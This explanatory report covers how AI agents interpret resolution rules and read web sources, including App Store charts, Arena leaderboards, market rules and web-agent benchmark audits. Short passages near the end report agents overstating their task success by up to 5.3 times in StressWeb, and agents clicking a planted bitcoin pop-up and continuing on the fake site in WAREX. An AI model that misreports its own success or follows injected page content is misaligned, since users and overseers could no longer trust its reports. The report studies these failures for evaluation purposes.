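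Following the user's purpose sometimes means reading the text literally. If a user pastes in a contract and asks how it should settle, they want its words applied, and the agent should apply them literally. The agent also needs some evidence of the user's purpose, such as earlier messages or the document they are working on. Without any, it may assume whichever purpose makes its preferred answer correct.

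### How language models read ambiguous rules

If an agent isn't told whether to follow a question's wording or its purpose, its answer depends partly on the model it runs on. Nunes and colleagues measured how much weight models give to each. In their first experiment, 115 people and four models, each run 240 times, judged whether characters in short stories had broken a rule. The stories used four rules, including the one about shoes, and covered every combination of breaking or respecting the wording and the purpose. Some stories were written after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised published answers. Both wording and purpose affected the judgements of people and of all four models.

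A follow-up with four newer models found that wording had roughly twice the effect of purpose, with estimates ranging from 1.75 to 2.72 for wording and from 0.8 to 1.19 for purpose. The models' average ratings also correlated closely with people's, with a median correlation of about 0.91. That figure is probably higher because half of the cases were easy ones in which wording and purpose agreed.

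The models differed most where wording and purpose conflicted. In another experiment, the researchers told models to reflect before answering. When a character had broken only the wording, Claude 3 Opus found a violation 98% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 70%. When a character had defeated only the purpose, they found one 24% and 49% of the time, respectively. Claude thus relied much more on the wording than Gemini did. These models are old, but newer ones do not all agree either, and giving them more time to reason mostly made no difference.

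*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found much less stability. The researchers gave 15 models 138 disputes based on real insurance contracts and phrased each question in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" or by adding a "not". Such small changes could reverse a model's answer. The models' judgements were at best moderately correlated with those of 1,338 people who judged the same disputes. The results probably differ from those of Nunes and colleagues partly because the insurance cases depended on exactly what a word covers, such as whether a car's satellite navigation system is an "accessory", and had no stated purpose to help settle them. Most of the models were also openly downloadable, and the researchers read each answer from the probability of its first word, which gives a model no chance to reason.

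The study was partly a response to an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who had asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that anyone who asks a model such a question assumes there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably supply it. An agent that asks itself what "perform" means makes the same assumption. It would learn more by asking which meanings are reasonable and what each implies for the case.

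Models also disagree when they have a long, careful text to work from. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's complete Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. Each model had to decide whether a chatbot's reply complied with the rules, broke them or was ambiguous. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when perfect, was 0.42. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 48% of cases. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same principles. The researchers had designed the scenarios to set one value against another, so agreement on everyday cases is probably higher.

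The measured failure rate depended heavily on how the judges' verdicts were combined. In the scenarios where OpenAI's own models behaved most differently from each other, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough.

He et al. tested whether instructions about interpretation reduce this kind of disagreement. Five openly available models judged real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Without instructions about interpretation, all five leaned towards broad readings, though how strongly varied with the model and the rule.

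The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and told the models how to interpret them, using one of 12 strategies borrowed from law. These included a narrow reading close to the text and a broad one that followed the purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is

−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of judges giving each verdict. It is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy to follow. Naming one generally helped, though some strategies did little for some rules.

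Five models told to read narrowly may all miss a question's purpose, so greater consistency does not make an interpretation correct. A single agent can still use the strategies as a test by applying the criteria once narrowly and once broadly. If both readings give the same answer, it does not need to choose between them. For Kalshi's rules and Cardi B, the answers would probably differ, and the agent would then know that its choice of interpretation decides the result.

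Models predict fairly well how people will settle a dispute. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and took each model's majority answer from three attempts. The best model matched the final resolution in 89.6% of cases and the worst in 71.4%. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but searches could still return later pages, so some models may have seen the result. The score also measures agreement with token holders, and many traders rejected their decisions on Strategy and on Zelenskyy's suit. Agreement among models is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kota found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three models settling Kalshi questions.

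The same models were poor at predicting disputes from a market's rules. Wen and colleagues showed four of them the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones. The most accurate model classified 57% of the markets correctly, and two did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, not from the wording. The result could also mean that the models are bad at noticing ambiguous wording, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, an agent that found its criteria clear at the start should reread them once it knows what happened, and compare any new reading with its original definition.

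## Regional versions and display settings of web pages

After an agent chooses a definition, the source page it opens may differ from the one the user would see at the same address. Tech Dev Notes, a site that records App Store rankings, at one point listed ChatGPT second in the United States and first in Antigua and Barbuda.

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) estimated that the answers to about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches, depend on time or place. The figure probably understates the effect of place, because dataset builders tend to discard a question when annotators cannot agree on which country is meant. To study place separately, the researchers deleted the location from questions that named one and asked annotators whether the answer now depended on where the asker was. Annotators said yes for 37% to 46% of the questions, depending on the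 part of the dataset. That range is too high for questions in general, because all of these originally named a place.

### Why one address shows different pages

A website can estimate a visitor's country from their IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection. An agent usually runs in a data centre, so the site detects the data centre's location instead of the user's. To check for this, the agent can look up the location of its own IP address, then look on the page for a country name, a currency or a redirect to a regional web address. The most reliable fix is to choose the country in the page's menu, or in the web address if the site allows it, and check that the setting is still in place after the page reloads.

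If a site has no country setting, the agent needs a connection from the right country. A VPN provides one by routing traffic through a server there, but the server is not always where the provider says it is. Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026), in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, tested four commercial VPNs in 14 countries. They looked up the recorded location of each of 221 IP addresses, then timed its connection to a measuring device in the same city. Twenty-four addresses failed the first check and another 24 failed the second, which together make up 22% of the addresses. Some of those servers may still have been in the right country, because the checks were deliberately strict.

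Even when the location was right, two VPNs in one country could send visitors to different servers for the same website, sometimes in different countries. The study examined where those servers were and who ran them, so it doesn't show how often the visible text changed. *Not All Visitors are Bilingual* (2025), which examines websites in many languages, reports that many sites choose their language and layout by IP address, and that some detect a VPN and return a generic or restricted version. Its researchers replaced those sites with others, but an agent that has to check one particular chart can't switch to another site.

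Language and country are separate settings that agents easily confuse. Browsers send sites a list of preferred languages, and a site may use it to pick a regional version. Still, a page's language is weak evidence of its country. The country menu on Apple's chart page offers the US store in nine languages, so a page in Vietnamese can show the American chart. Apple's page for Antigua and Barbuda is in English, and the British spelling "organised" in the description of Gmail is one of the few hints that it isn't American. An agent should therefore set the language and the country separately, and use the country label to tell which chart it has opened.

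A signed-in account, or cookies from an earlier visit, can also change a page by carrying over a country, a filter or personal recommendations. The agent can test for this by reopening the page in a fresh browser without signing in. Doing so also clears any country the agent had chosen, so the agent should set the country after opening the fresh browser. If the user wants to know what their own account shows, the agent needs access to their session or a screenshot from them.

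The device matters because publishers often rank or arrange things differently for each one. ChatGPT was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in 2025, but on the iPad it came second to YouTube, according to MacTech's *Apple names this year's most downloaded App Store apps* (2025). Apple's chart page has a menu for iPhone, iPad, Mac, Watch and TV, and the agent should select the device there even if the page already shows the right chart.

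Category filters produce the same kind of error. Legal Sports Report's *Polymarket Hits Apple's No. 1 Sports App As US Return Nears* describes an app that ranked first among free sports apps, which is much easier than ranking first among all free apps. An older layout of Apple's *Top Charts* put four lists on one page, with ChatGPT as the top free app, HotSchedules as the top paid app, Roblox as the top free game and Minecraft as the top paid game. An agent that reads a page like this as plain text may lose the headings and find four apps at number one. It can match each list with its heading by viewing the page as a person would see it or by taking a screenshot.

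The time zone affects any question that contains "today" or "now". Many servers use UTC, so an agent and its user can disagree about which chart is today's. The agent should convert the time in the question to UTC and keep both times. For opening hours, it should use the shop's time zone.

Singh and colleagues' software saved the time of each visit, the IP address in use, and the page's address before and after any redirect. An agent can save the same details, along with the settings it selected. One line in its reply, such as "United States, iPhone, all categories, free apps, 16:00 UTC on 12 May", lets someone else repeat the check.

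### The rule for the top free app

Polymarket's rule for the top free app in the US Apple App Store, reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *#1 Free App in the US Apple App Store on May 12?*, fixes most of these settings. The market drew only about $20,000 in trading, but its rule is far more exact than the one for Cardi B's performance. The winner is the app in first place on the US iPhone chart for free apps at noon Eastern Time on the date in the title. The rule also lists the steps for finding the chart (open the US App Store on an iPhone, tap "Apps" at the bottom, scroll to "Top Free Apps" and tap "See All") and gives a web address.

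Each phrase excludes at least one chart that an agent could otherwise have used:

| Phrase in the rule | Readings it rules out |
|---|---|
| "in the United States" | Other countries' charts and any worldwide ranking |
| "iPhone" | The charts for iPad, Mac, Watch and TV |
| "Apple App Store" | Google's app store for Android phones |
| "overall" | Charts for one category, such as sports |
| "Top Charts" | Apps that Apple's editors recommend, and rankings by other companies |
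| "Free Apps" | The paid chart |
| "ranked #1" | A place near the top |
| "12:00 PM ET" | The leader at any other hour, including midnight |
| "on the specified date" | Other days, and charts that cover a whole year |
| The click on "Apps" | The separate chart for games |

The last two rows exclude charts that are easy to mistake for the right one. Apple publishes annual rankings under similar names, such as its *2025 Top Paid Apps Chart* (2025), and a search engine could well return one of these before the daily chart. Apple also ranks games separately from apps, though "overall" might suggest a combined list, so a game couldn't win this market even if it had more downloads than any app.

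The address specifies the country and the device but not which list to read. Apple's current chart page has separate lists for apps and games, each with a switch between free and paid, and the clicks identify the right one. However, following the clicks requires an iPhone with an American Apple account, because the store shown on a phone depends on the account's country. An agent in a data centre usually has only the web page. If the phone and the web page had different leaders at noon, it would be unclear under the rule which counts, so the agent should mention that it checked the web version.

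Noon Eastern Time is 16:00 UTC in May but 17:00 UTC in December, because of daylight saving. An agent that always assumes a five-hour difference would check the May chart an hour late. Apple shows no date or time beside its ranks, so the agent's own record is the only evidence of when it saw them.

Polymarket's rule for the top paid app has almost the same wording as its rule for the top free app. In November 2025 the two rules also gave the same web address, as Polymarket Explorer's *Will HotSchedules be #1 Paid App in the US Apple App Store* (2025) shows. By 19 December the paid rule gave a different address, which specifies the top paid list, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will Procreate Pocket be #1 Paid App in the US* (2025). The following June, Polymarket Explorer's *#1 Paid App in the US Apple App Store on June 12?* (2026) had the newer address, while its *#1 Free App in the US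 Apple App Store on June 15?* (2026) still had the old one.

Polymarket may have changed the rule for its paid-app market because Apple rebuilt its web store on 3 November. AppleInsider's *Apple finally brings the full App Store experience to the web* covers the redesign. Free and paid apps used to appear on one page, so the same address worked for both markets. The new store has a switch between them, so an agent that reuses the free chart's address for a question about paid apps could read the free list. The agent should take the address from the rule it is applying, then check that "Paid" is selected.

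### The audit of WebVoyager

Regional differences also make web agents' scores hard to compare. WebVoyager is a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Booking.com. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which two annotators independently reviewed every task. The audit found 11 shortcomings, five in the tasks and six in how developers had run and scored them.

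A web page can change with the visitor's location. The sports site ESPN shows or hides some sports on its homepage depending on where the visitor is, so a task about ice hockey can take more steps in one country than in another. Amazon changes its language, and sites in the European Union may open with a cookie notice that the agent must dismiss. Yet only three of the 11 published results in the comparison came with a location. Two were for an agent run from India and one was for an agent run from the United States. The Indian results were higher, but they came from a different agent and a different scoring method, so they don't show whether location had an effect.

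Another problem was that more than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had since passed, such as a hotel stay in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. One team moved the dates forward by eight months, while many others did not explain what they had done. The choice affects the difficulty, because an agent often has to click through a booking calendar one month at a time. Other tasks depended on the current time. One was to find locksmiths in Texas City that were open now but not open 24 hours, so its correct answer changes during the day.

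The researchers repaired the tasks much as an agent can repair a user's question. Each task now names its website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. A script calculates the dates when the test begins, so the Bali stay always starts 20 days ahead. "Open now" became "open at 10.00AM". For consistency, they recommend running the test from an American IP address.

Some of the repairs are incomplete. The locksmith task still doesn't give a day, and a locksmith who opens at 10 on Tuesday may be closed on Sunday. The Bali stay also changed from three nights to four, presumably by accident. Neither problem matters much for a benchmark, but a user who wanted three nights would notice the extra night.

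Two researchers reviewed each of the 535 tasks in the revised set, which comes with written criteria for success, and the reported agreement between annotators was 95.9%. That agreement suggests that the criteria are clear, but it does not show that the regional problem is solved. Two people who review the same run see the same regional version of the page, so they could agree on a result that would have been different in another country.

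The researchers then tested Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in early 2025. It completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original set. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com. With 535 tasks, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance alone cannot explain the 18-point gap.

Location may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation because much else changed. OpenAI had left out an unknown number of tasks and had not disclosed how it judged success. The revised test required agents to stay on the named website and allowed retries only after outside problems such as a site outage or a CAPTCHA, a check meant to block automated visitors. The researchers had also replaced about 15% of the original tasks, easy ones whose answers a model might remember, with harder ones.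 It is also not known where OpenAI ran its test, and if it was in the United States, location may have made no difference.

A rough calculation shows how much the easy tasks could explain. Suppose Operator had passed all of them, and that they made up 15% of the tasks OpenAI used. Its success rate on the remaining tasks would have been

(87 − 15) / 85 = 85%.

Dropping the easy tasks would therefore lower the score by only about two points. Even if Operator had then failed every replacement, its score would have been 72%, above the 68.6% it received. Some of the gap must come from the other changes, but we can't tell from the two scores how much each change contributed. To isolate the effect of location, a developer would have to run one agent on the same tasks from several countries at the same time, which Akkil and colleagues did not do.

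### Which country to assume

A user may ask whether ChatGPT is number one in the App Store without naming a country. If the conversation or the user's settings make the country clear, the agent should use that country. Otherwise, it can use the user's country, the country of its own server, the site's default or the largest market.

The user's country is usually the best choice, because people mostly ask about the services and rules that apply to them. It can be wrong, for example when a British journalist is writing about American apps. The agent also may not know where the user is, and the user's language is a poor way to guess. Wang and Suresh (2026) point out in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* that immigrants and international students often write in the language they find most comfortable, which may be unrelated to the country whose rules they need.

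Models nevertheless use the language of a question as a clue to which country it concerns. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short prompts about laws and public services, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When they told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts assumed the United States and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts assumed China. Without that instruction, the models more often compared several countries or kept to general principles. Among the American models, the instruction raised the share of responses that assumed a single country from 37% to 76%. A verification task puts similar pressure on an agent to choose one country, since the user typically expects a yes or a no.

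The server's country is a poor guide to what the user meant. It makes the answer depend on where a company rents its computers, which the user can't see and which may change from one day to the next. Its advantage is that developers can compare test results if every test runs from the United States.

Using the site's default is easier to justify when the publisher chose it deliberately, such as a worldwide chart that everyone sees first. The user can then open the same address and check the answer. But many sites have no fixed default and choose a country from the visitor's IP address. On those sites, accepting the default means using the country of the server the agent runs on.

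The largest market is often the most likely single guess, and it tends to have the most evidence available, but it can still be wrong for most users. Suppose 40% of the people who ask a question in English live in the United States, and no other country accounts for more than 15%. The American chart is then the best guess for a user about whom nothing is known, but it is wrong for 60% of users if each wants the chart for their own country. The errors also always fall on people from smaller countries.

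Models already tend to answer for the largest market without being told to. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages with questions that did not name a country, such as what the emergency phone number is. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, although it would have been correct for only 26% of the relevant cases. The difference overstates the harm, because models most often gave the local answer and added the American one. The American answer replaced the local one in 6.5% of responses. Among countries that share a language, models favoured those with more people, so a question in Spanish was more likely to get Mexico's answer than Honduras's. *LUCid* (2026), a study of how assistants use information about a user, found that models without that information mostly assumed a Western location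 and did not mention the ambiguity.

Developers can instruct an agent to counter this habit. One of the prompts in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a test of how models handle ambiguous requests, includes instructions not to "default to the most prominent interpretation" and not to ask about anything with "a clear conventional default". These instructions conflict when the most prominent interpretation is also the conventional one, as many Americans would consider the US chart to be. Whether a default is conventional depends on who is asking, and the agent doesn't know that.

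The agent can check whether a chart varies by country by switching countries in Apple's menu, which takes a few seconds. If the charts differ, the agent can give the result for the most likely country and name that country in the first sentence, as Wang and Suresh recommend for answers about laws and public services. "ChatGPT is second on the US iPhone chart" is useful even to a reader in Antigua, who can see that the ranking is for another country.

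## Pages that change, move or stop publishing

An agent can select the right country and device and still read the wrong figure, because the page may have changed since the date in the question. One example is Arena, a website whose leaderboards rank AI models by the votes of visitors, who type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which runs from July 2025 to October 2026, has examples of a new appearance, which doesn't affect the original question, and of three kinds of change that do: a moved or renamed item, a new default or method behind an old label, and data that Arena stopped publishing.

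### Checking for each kind of change

On 24 September 2026, Arena redesigned its leaderboard overview page. If a redesign only moves columns and buttons, the agent can keep its definition and look for the same figure in its new place. It should first confirm that the column heading, the unit and the publisher's explanation of the figure have not changed. If the agent has a copy from before the redesign, it can also compare a figure that should never change, such as last year's final result, with the one on the new page.

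Renaming is riskier because an old name can be reused for something new. On 2 March 2026, Arena gave the name "grok-imagine-image" to the latest version of an image model on one leaderboard and added a date to the older version's name. An agent that searches for the name in a question from February will find the wrong model. It should look for the publisher's notice of the change, then match a detail that renaming does not change, such as the release date. Under Kalshi's terms for a contract on the leaderboard, a bet on a model stays with that model if it is renamed.

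A new scoring method can change the answer even when the score keeps its name. Arena's Steerability score used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Since 30 September 2026, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. The leader could therefore have changed that day without any model getting better or worse. To catch this, the agent should read the publisher's change notes from the date in the question to today. If there are no notes, many scores jumping on the same day may mean that the method changed.

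When data seem to be missing, the agent should first rule out a temporary fault by reloading the page and trying again later. It can then look for a notice that the publisher has dropped the figure, and for a table that might replace it. For example, on 10 March 2026, Arena dropped a category on its video leaderboards that counted only votes from the person who wrote the prompt. Arena explained that nobody else could vote any more, so a separate category was unnecessary. For new votes, the remaining table is a good substitute, but it may still include older votes from other people.

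### Style control

The setting that has caused the most trouble for anyone asking which chatbot is best is style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it when LMSYS, a research group, ran the leaderboard. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and chooses the strengths that best fit the votes. The chance that model A beats model B is

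1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB)).

Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄)).

The four z values measure differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and each γ measures how strongly voters respond to one of those differences. For length, z is the difference divided by the total, then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) give about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. Length matters most by far, with a γ of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, the next largest.

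The leaderboard normally ranks models by which answers people preferred. Style control adjusts the ranking to estimate which answers they would have preferred if both had been equally long and similarly formatted. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate. As LMSYS acknowledged, an answer that works through its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the adjustment could then remove some credit the model deserved.

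In August 2024, turning style control on moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th overall and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest was first overall either way. But in the hard-prompts category, it was alone in first place with style control off and tied with models from Anthropic and Google with it on. If a rule went by rank and broke ties alphabetically, the same votes would have made OpenAI the winner with the setting off and Anthropic the winner with it on.

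Style control began as an option and later became the default on the text leaderboard. A market rule for December 2025 described it as the default, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party record, still did so in October 2026. Arena's changelog doesn't date that switch, but it shows that on 26 August 2025 Arena made the ordinary ranking the default on the leaderboard for models with web search, because style affected votes differently there. An agent therefore can't assume that two leaderboards on the same site have the same default.

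The adjustment could also change. In a post about "sentiment control", Arena added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the calculation, which lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7. Arena said it would extend this extra adjustment to every category. If it became part of style control, a rule that required "style control on" would refer to a different ranking from the one its writer meant.

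### How market rules came to name the setting

Someone who asks which company has the best AI model is unlikely to mention style control, but Polymarket has to specify it because the setting could decide who gets paid. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) reproduces a rule that requires the setting to be off. The rule in its *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)* uses the same page at the same hour, but with the setting on. Traders put about $5 million into the first market and $1 million into the second. Apart from the label in brackets, the titles differ only in "best" and "top", which mean the same thing to most people.

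Accrue, another site that lists market rules, has earlier versions. Its *Which company has best AI model end of October?* and *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)* cover 2025, and both markets resolved to Google. The change from score to rank came between Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17? (Style Control Off)* and *Best AI model on May 8? (Style Control Off)*.

| Date of check | Style control | Ordered first by | If tied |
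|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Off | Arena Score | Alphabetical order of companies |
| 31 December 2025 | "default (style control on)" | Arena Score | Alphabetical order of companies |
| 17 April 2026 | Off | Score | Alphabetical order of models |
| 8 May 2026 | Off | Rank | Score first |
| 30 June 2026 | Off in one market, on in the other | Rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order of companies |

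A rule's wording for a setting can also become outdated. The rule in Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, a market for 2025, required style control to be "unchecked". A Kalshi market listed in Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* specifies "Remove Style Control". If the page uses that label, leaving the box unchecked keeps style control on, the opposite of what the older rule was meant to ensure. Requiring style control to be "off" is safer because it describes the result, whatever the button is called.

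The meaning of "rank" on the leaderboard also changed. Until November 2025, models could share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals (ranges of plausible scores) lay entirely above its own. On 14 November, LMArena published a new method, which Arena describes as giving each model a unique rank based on its score. A separate "rank spread" now shows the range of places that the confidence intervals allow.

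With style control on, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard of 22 October 2026, as recorded by LLM Reference, with 1517.2 points and an interval from 1510.6 to 1523.8. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1508.7, with intervals extending up to 1515.5 and 1516.8. Those intervals overlap with Gemini's, so all three would have ranked first under the old method. A rule that broke ties alphabetically without first comparing scores would have chosen Anthropic, although its model was 8.5 points behind Google's.

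Polymarket's 2026 rule avoids this problem by breaking ties in rank by score before using alphabetical order. The model with the highest score ranks first under either method, because no other model's interval can lie entirely above its own. Ordering by rank and then by score therefore gives the same winner as ordering by score alone. The word "unrounded" matters when two models have the same displayed score, as Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder did, because their full scores may differ in a later decimal place.

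The June 2026 rules still named the source as the "Chatbot Arena LLM Leaderboard" at lmarena.ai, although Arena had announced on 28 January that it had dropped "LM" from its name and moved to arena.ai. Based on that announcement, an agent can treat the new site as the named source. The ranking may still differ, so the agent has to check the setting and the method.

### What a page showed on an earlier date

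A page may have changed between the date in a question and the day an agent opens it. In January 2026, Bosse and colleagues had AI agents settle a question about Safe Streets and Roads for All (SS4A), a US grant programme for road safety. The question was whether the Department of Transportation would list any awards for the 2025 financial year on its SS4A awards pages between 15 October and 31 December 2025.

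Gemini 3 Pro opened the current page, found a "last updated" date within the period and answered the question without checking further. Claude Opus 4.5 was more careful and, depending on its instructions, either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found copies from the period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of saved web pages.

If the page's "last updated" date is accurate and applies to the whole page, an award visible in January was already there on that date. But the date doesn't show what the last edit changed. The department could have listed the award in early October and corrected a spelling mistake in November. Some sites also update the date automatically, or apply it to the text of a page but not to a table within it.

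If an award is missing from one snapshot taken during the period and appears in a later one from the same period, the two prove that the department added it in that time. Proving that the department added none is harder. A snapshot from 20 December that shows no awards leaves eleven days uncovered, so the agent needs one from the end of the period or later. Even then, it has to assume that the department did not add an award and then remove it.

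An archive usually saves a page as it first loads, so a copy of Arena's text leaderboard would probably have style control on. With that setting, it would be the wrong evidence for a market that requires style control to be off. Bosse and colleagues found that most current agents struggle with data that appear only after a click, and an archived page may not contain such data at all.

The publisher's own record of past versions is often better than a snapshot. Arena has released a dataset of every leaderboard it has published, with publication dates and, for four of its ten arenas, separate tables with and without style control. But such records can have gaps. In a discussion titled *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that Gemini Flash 3.5 was in the top ten on the website but missing from the dataset. An Arena representative then added it by hand.

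A publisher may also recalculate old figures. In October 2025, Arena changed which prompts count as coding and applied the new rule to past votes. In autumn 2026, it announced recalculated Steerability scores for its public datasets. The same day can then have two scores, the one Arena published at the time and the one it would calculate now. For a question about what the leaderboard showed, the agent should use the published score and check that a historical file contains published scores, not revised ones.

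### When the source is unavailable

In the June 2026 markets, if the leaderboard was down at noon on 30 June, Polymarket would wait and use the first check after it came back. This rule lets traders know in advance how the market will settle, but the result may describe a later date than the one in the question. Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard on 22 October 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon led it on 28 October. A delay from the first date to the second wouldn't have affected a market on which company was first, because Google makes both models, but it would have changed the winner of a market on which model was first.

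An agent should wait if the fault is likely to be brief and the figure won't change in the meantime, as with a final election result. For a live ranking, the nearest snapshot is usually better. How much better depends on how often the ranking changes. Suppose the lead changes at random about once every 30 days. The chance that it did not change in the t days between the snapshot and the date in the question is

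e^(−t/30).

That is about 90% for a snapshot three days away and 63% for one two weeks away. Snapshots from before and after the date are stronger evidence if they agree, though a model that led only briefly between them would not appear in either. The agent should give the date of any snapshot it uses so the user can judge the gap.

Another source can help if it measures the same thing. If the leaderboard closed permanently, the June rules would have allowed "another resolution source" without naming one. LLM Reference copies Arena's scores, but its table combines scores from different dates. The first row comes from the 28 October leaderboard and most of the others from 22 October, and the models in the first two rows each ranked first on their own date. The table therefore doesn't show the ranking on any single date.

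Polymarket sometimes uses a different rule for the same source. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* covers a 2026 market that resolves to "No" if the leaderboard becomes permanently unavailable. An agent should not copy this rule, for the same reason it should not copy Kalshi's rule for missing charts.

Annulling a question is the last resort. For a user's question, an agent can reasonably reload the page first, then look for the publisher's dated records, then for snapshots, and then for another source. If none of these covers the date and settings in the question, the agent should say that it could not establish the answer and give the closest dated figure it found. If the user supplied a contract with its own fallback rule, that rule takes priority.

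### How agents handle altered and failing pages

Two recent tests measured how well agents cope when websites fail or behave unexpectedly. Most tasks were activities such as shopping and filling in forms, not checking facts, but an agent needs some of the same skills to read a chart.

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, placed a program between agents and websites to delay or replace pages. They used 1,415 tasks from three existing benchmarks, and the agents in the main experiment were built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For a network error, the agent waited ten seconds and then saw an error page. For a server error, it saw error code 500. In a second round, the researchers told the agents to reload the page after a temporary error. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

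| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to reload | Server error | Server error, told to reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, agents facing a network error gave up after about three steps on average, compared with nearly 13 steps normally. An agent that gave up this early in a verification task would report that it could not establish an answer, when reloading the page might have revealed it. Telling agents to reload helped on WebArena but made little difference on REAL, where the drop from 4.5% to 3.6% is a single task. The near-complete recovery on WebVoyager is less certain, because Kara and colleagues put the gain after server errors there at 0.25% in their text, while the figures in their table imply 11 percentage points.

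WebVoyager's agent handled server errors better partly because its developers had programmed it to go to Google when it encountered one. This is useful for a shopping task but risky when a question names its source, because the agent may come back with a figure from a different chart. The researchers told agents to reload the page "rather than using Google".

Some agents also failed to notice when they had left the right website. The researchers added a pop-up offering free bitcoin to the 112 REAL tasks, and the three models clicked on it in 87% to 98% of cases. Some agents then tried to finish the task on the fake site it led to, including one that searched there for a laptop.

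For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites and used them to test newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models attempted 149 tasks under one normal condition and six with a deliberate disturbance. The researchers scored each model by the share of intermediate checkpoints it passed. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint under all seven conditions.

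The models passed about 54% of checkpoints on average under normal conditions. The average fell to 50% with cluttered page code, 46% when elements were rotated, resized or shifted, 46% when actions failed at random 35% of the time, and 43% with pop-ups. It fell most when some buttons looked the same but needed a double click, to 31% if the page explained the new rule and 26% if it did not.

Those results suggest that agents handle a new appearance better than a familiar control that works differently. Agents may have similar trouble with a familiar label on a new ranking, but StressWeb tested clicking, not reading figures. A button that doesn't respond also shows the agent that something may be wrong, whereas a leaderboard with a changed default loads normally.

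The agents often missed even the visible signs. Bai and colleagues compared how many tasks agents said they had completed with how many they actually had. The agents overestimated their success even under normal conditions, and when buttons worked differently they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

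## How accurately agents establish outcomes

An agent's own claim of success is unreliable, so an independent check is needed to measure its accuracy. In January 2026, Bosse and colleagues had AI agents settle their 1,499 questions, all about events up to the end of December 2025, and then had an expert check a sample of the answers.

### The resolver and its results

The researchers gave every question to three web-searching agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Two had the same prompt and the third had a different one. If the three did not all agree, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the answer.

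The prompt required the agent to give a yes or no answer, a derivation and a list of weaknesses. The derivation had to be strong enough to persuade someone who had just lost money on the question and was looking for loopholes. It had to include links to the evidence and the exact text of every Google search. To list the weaknesses, the agent had to suppose that its derivation contained one subtle mistake and consider where it might be. According to the prompt, the agent's score would depend partly on how easily a reader could spot any errors.

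A record like this is most useful when the answer depends on having found nothing, because readers can then judge whether the searches were good enough. Checking it still takes time. People who resolved questions by hand with AI assistance took an average of 13 minutes per question and up to 55 minutes for the hardest.

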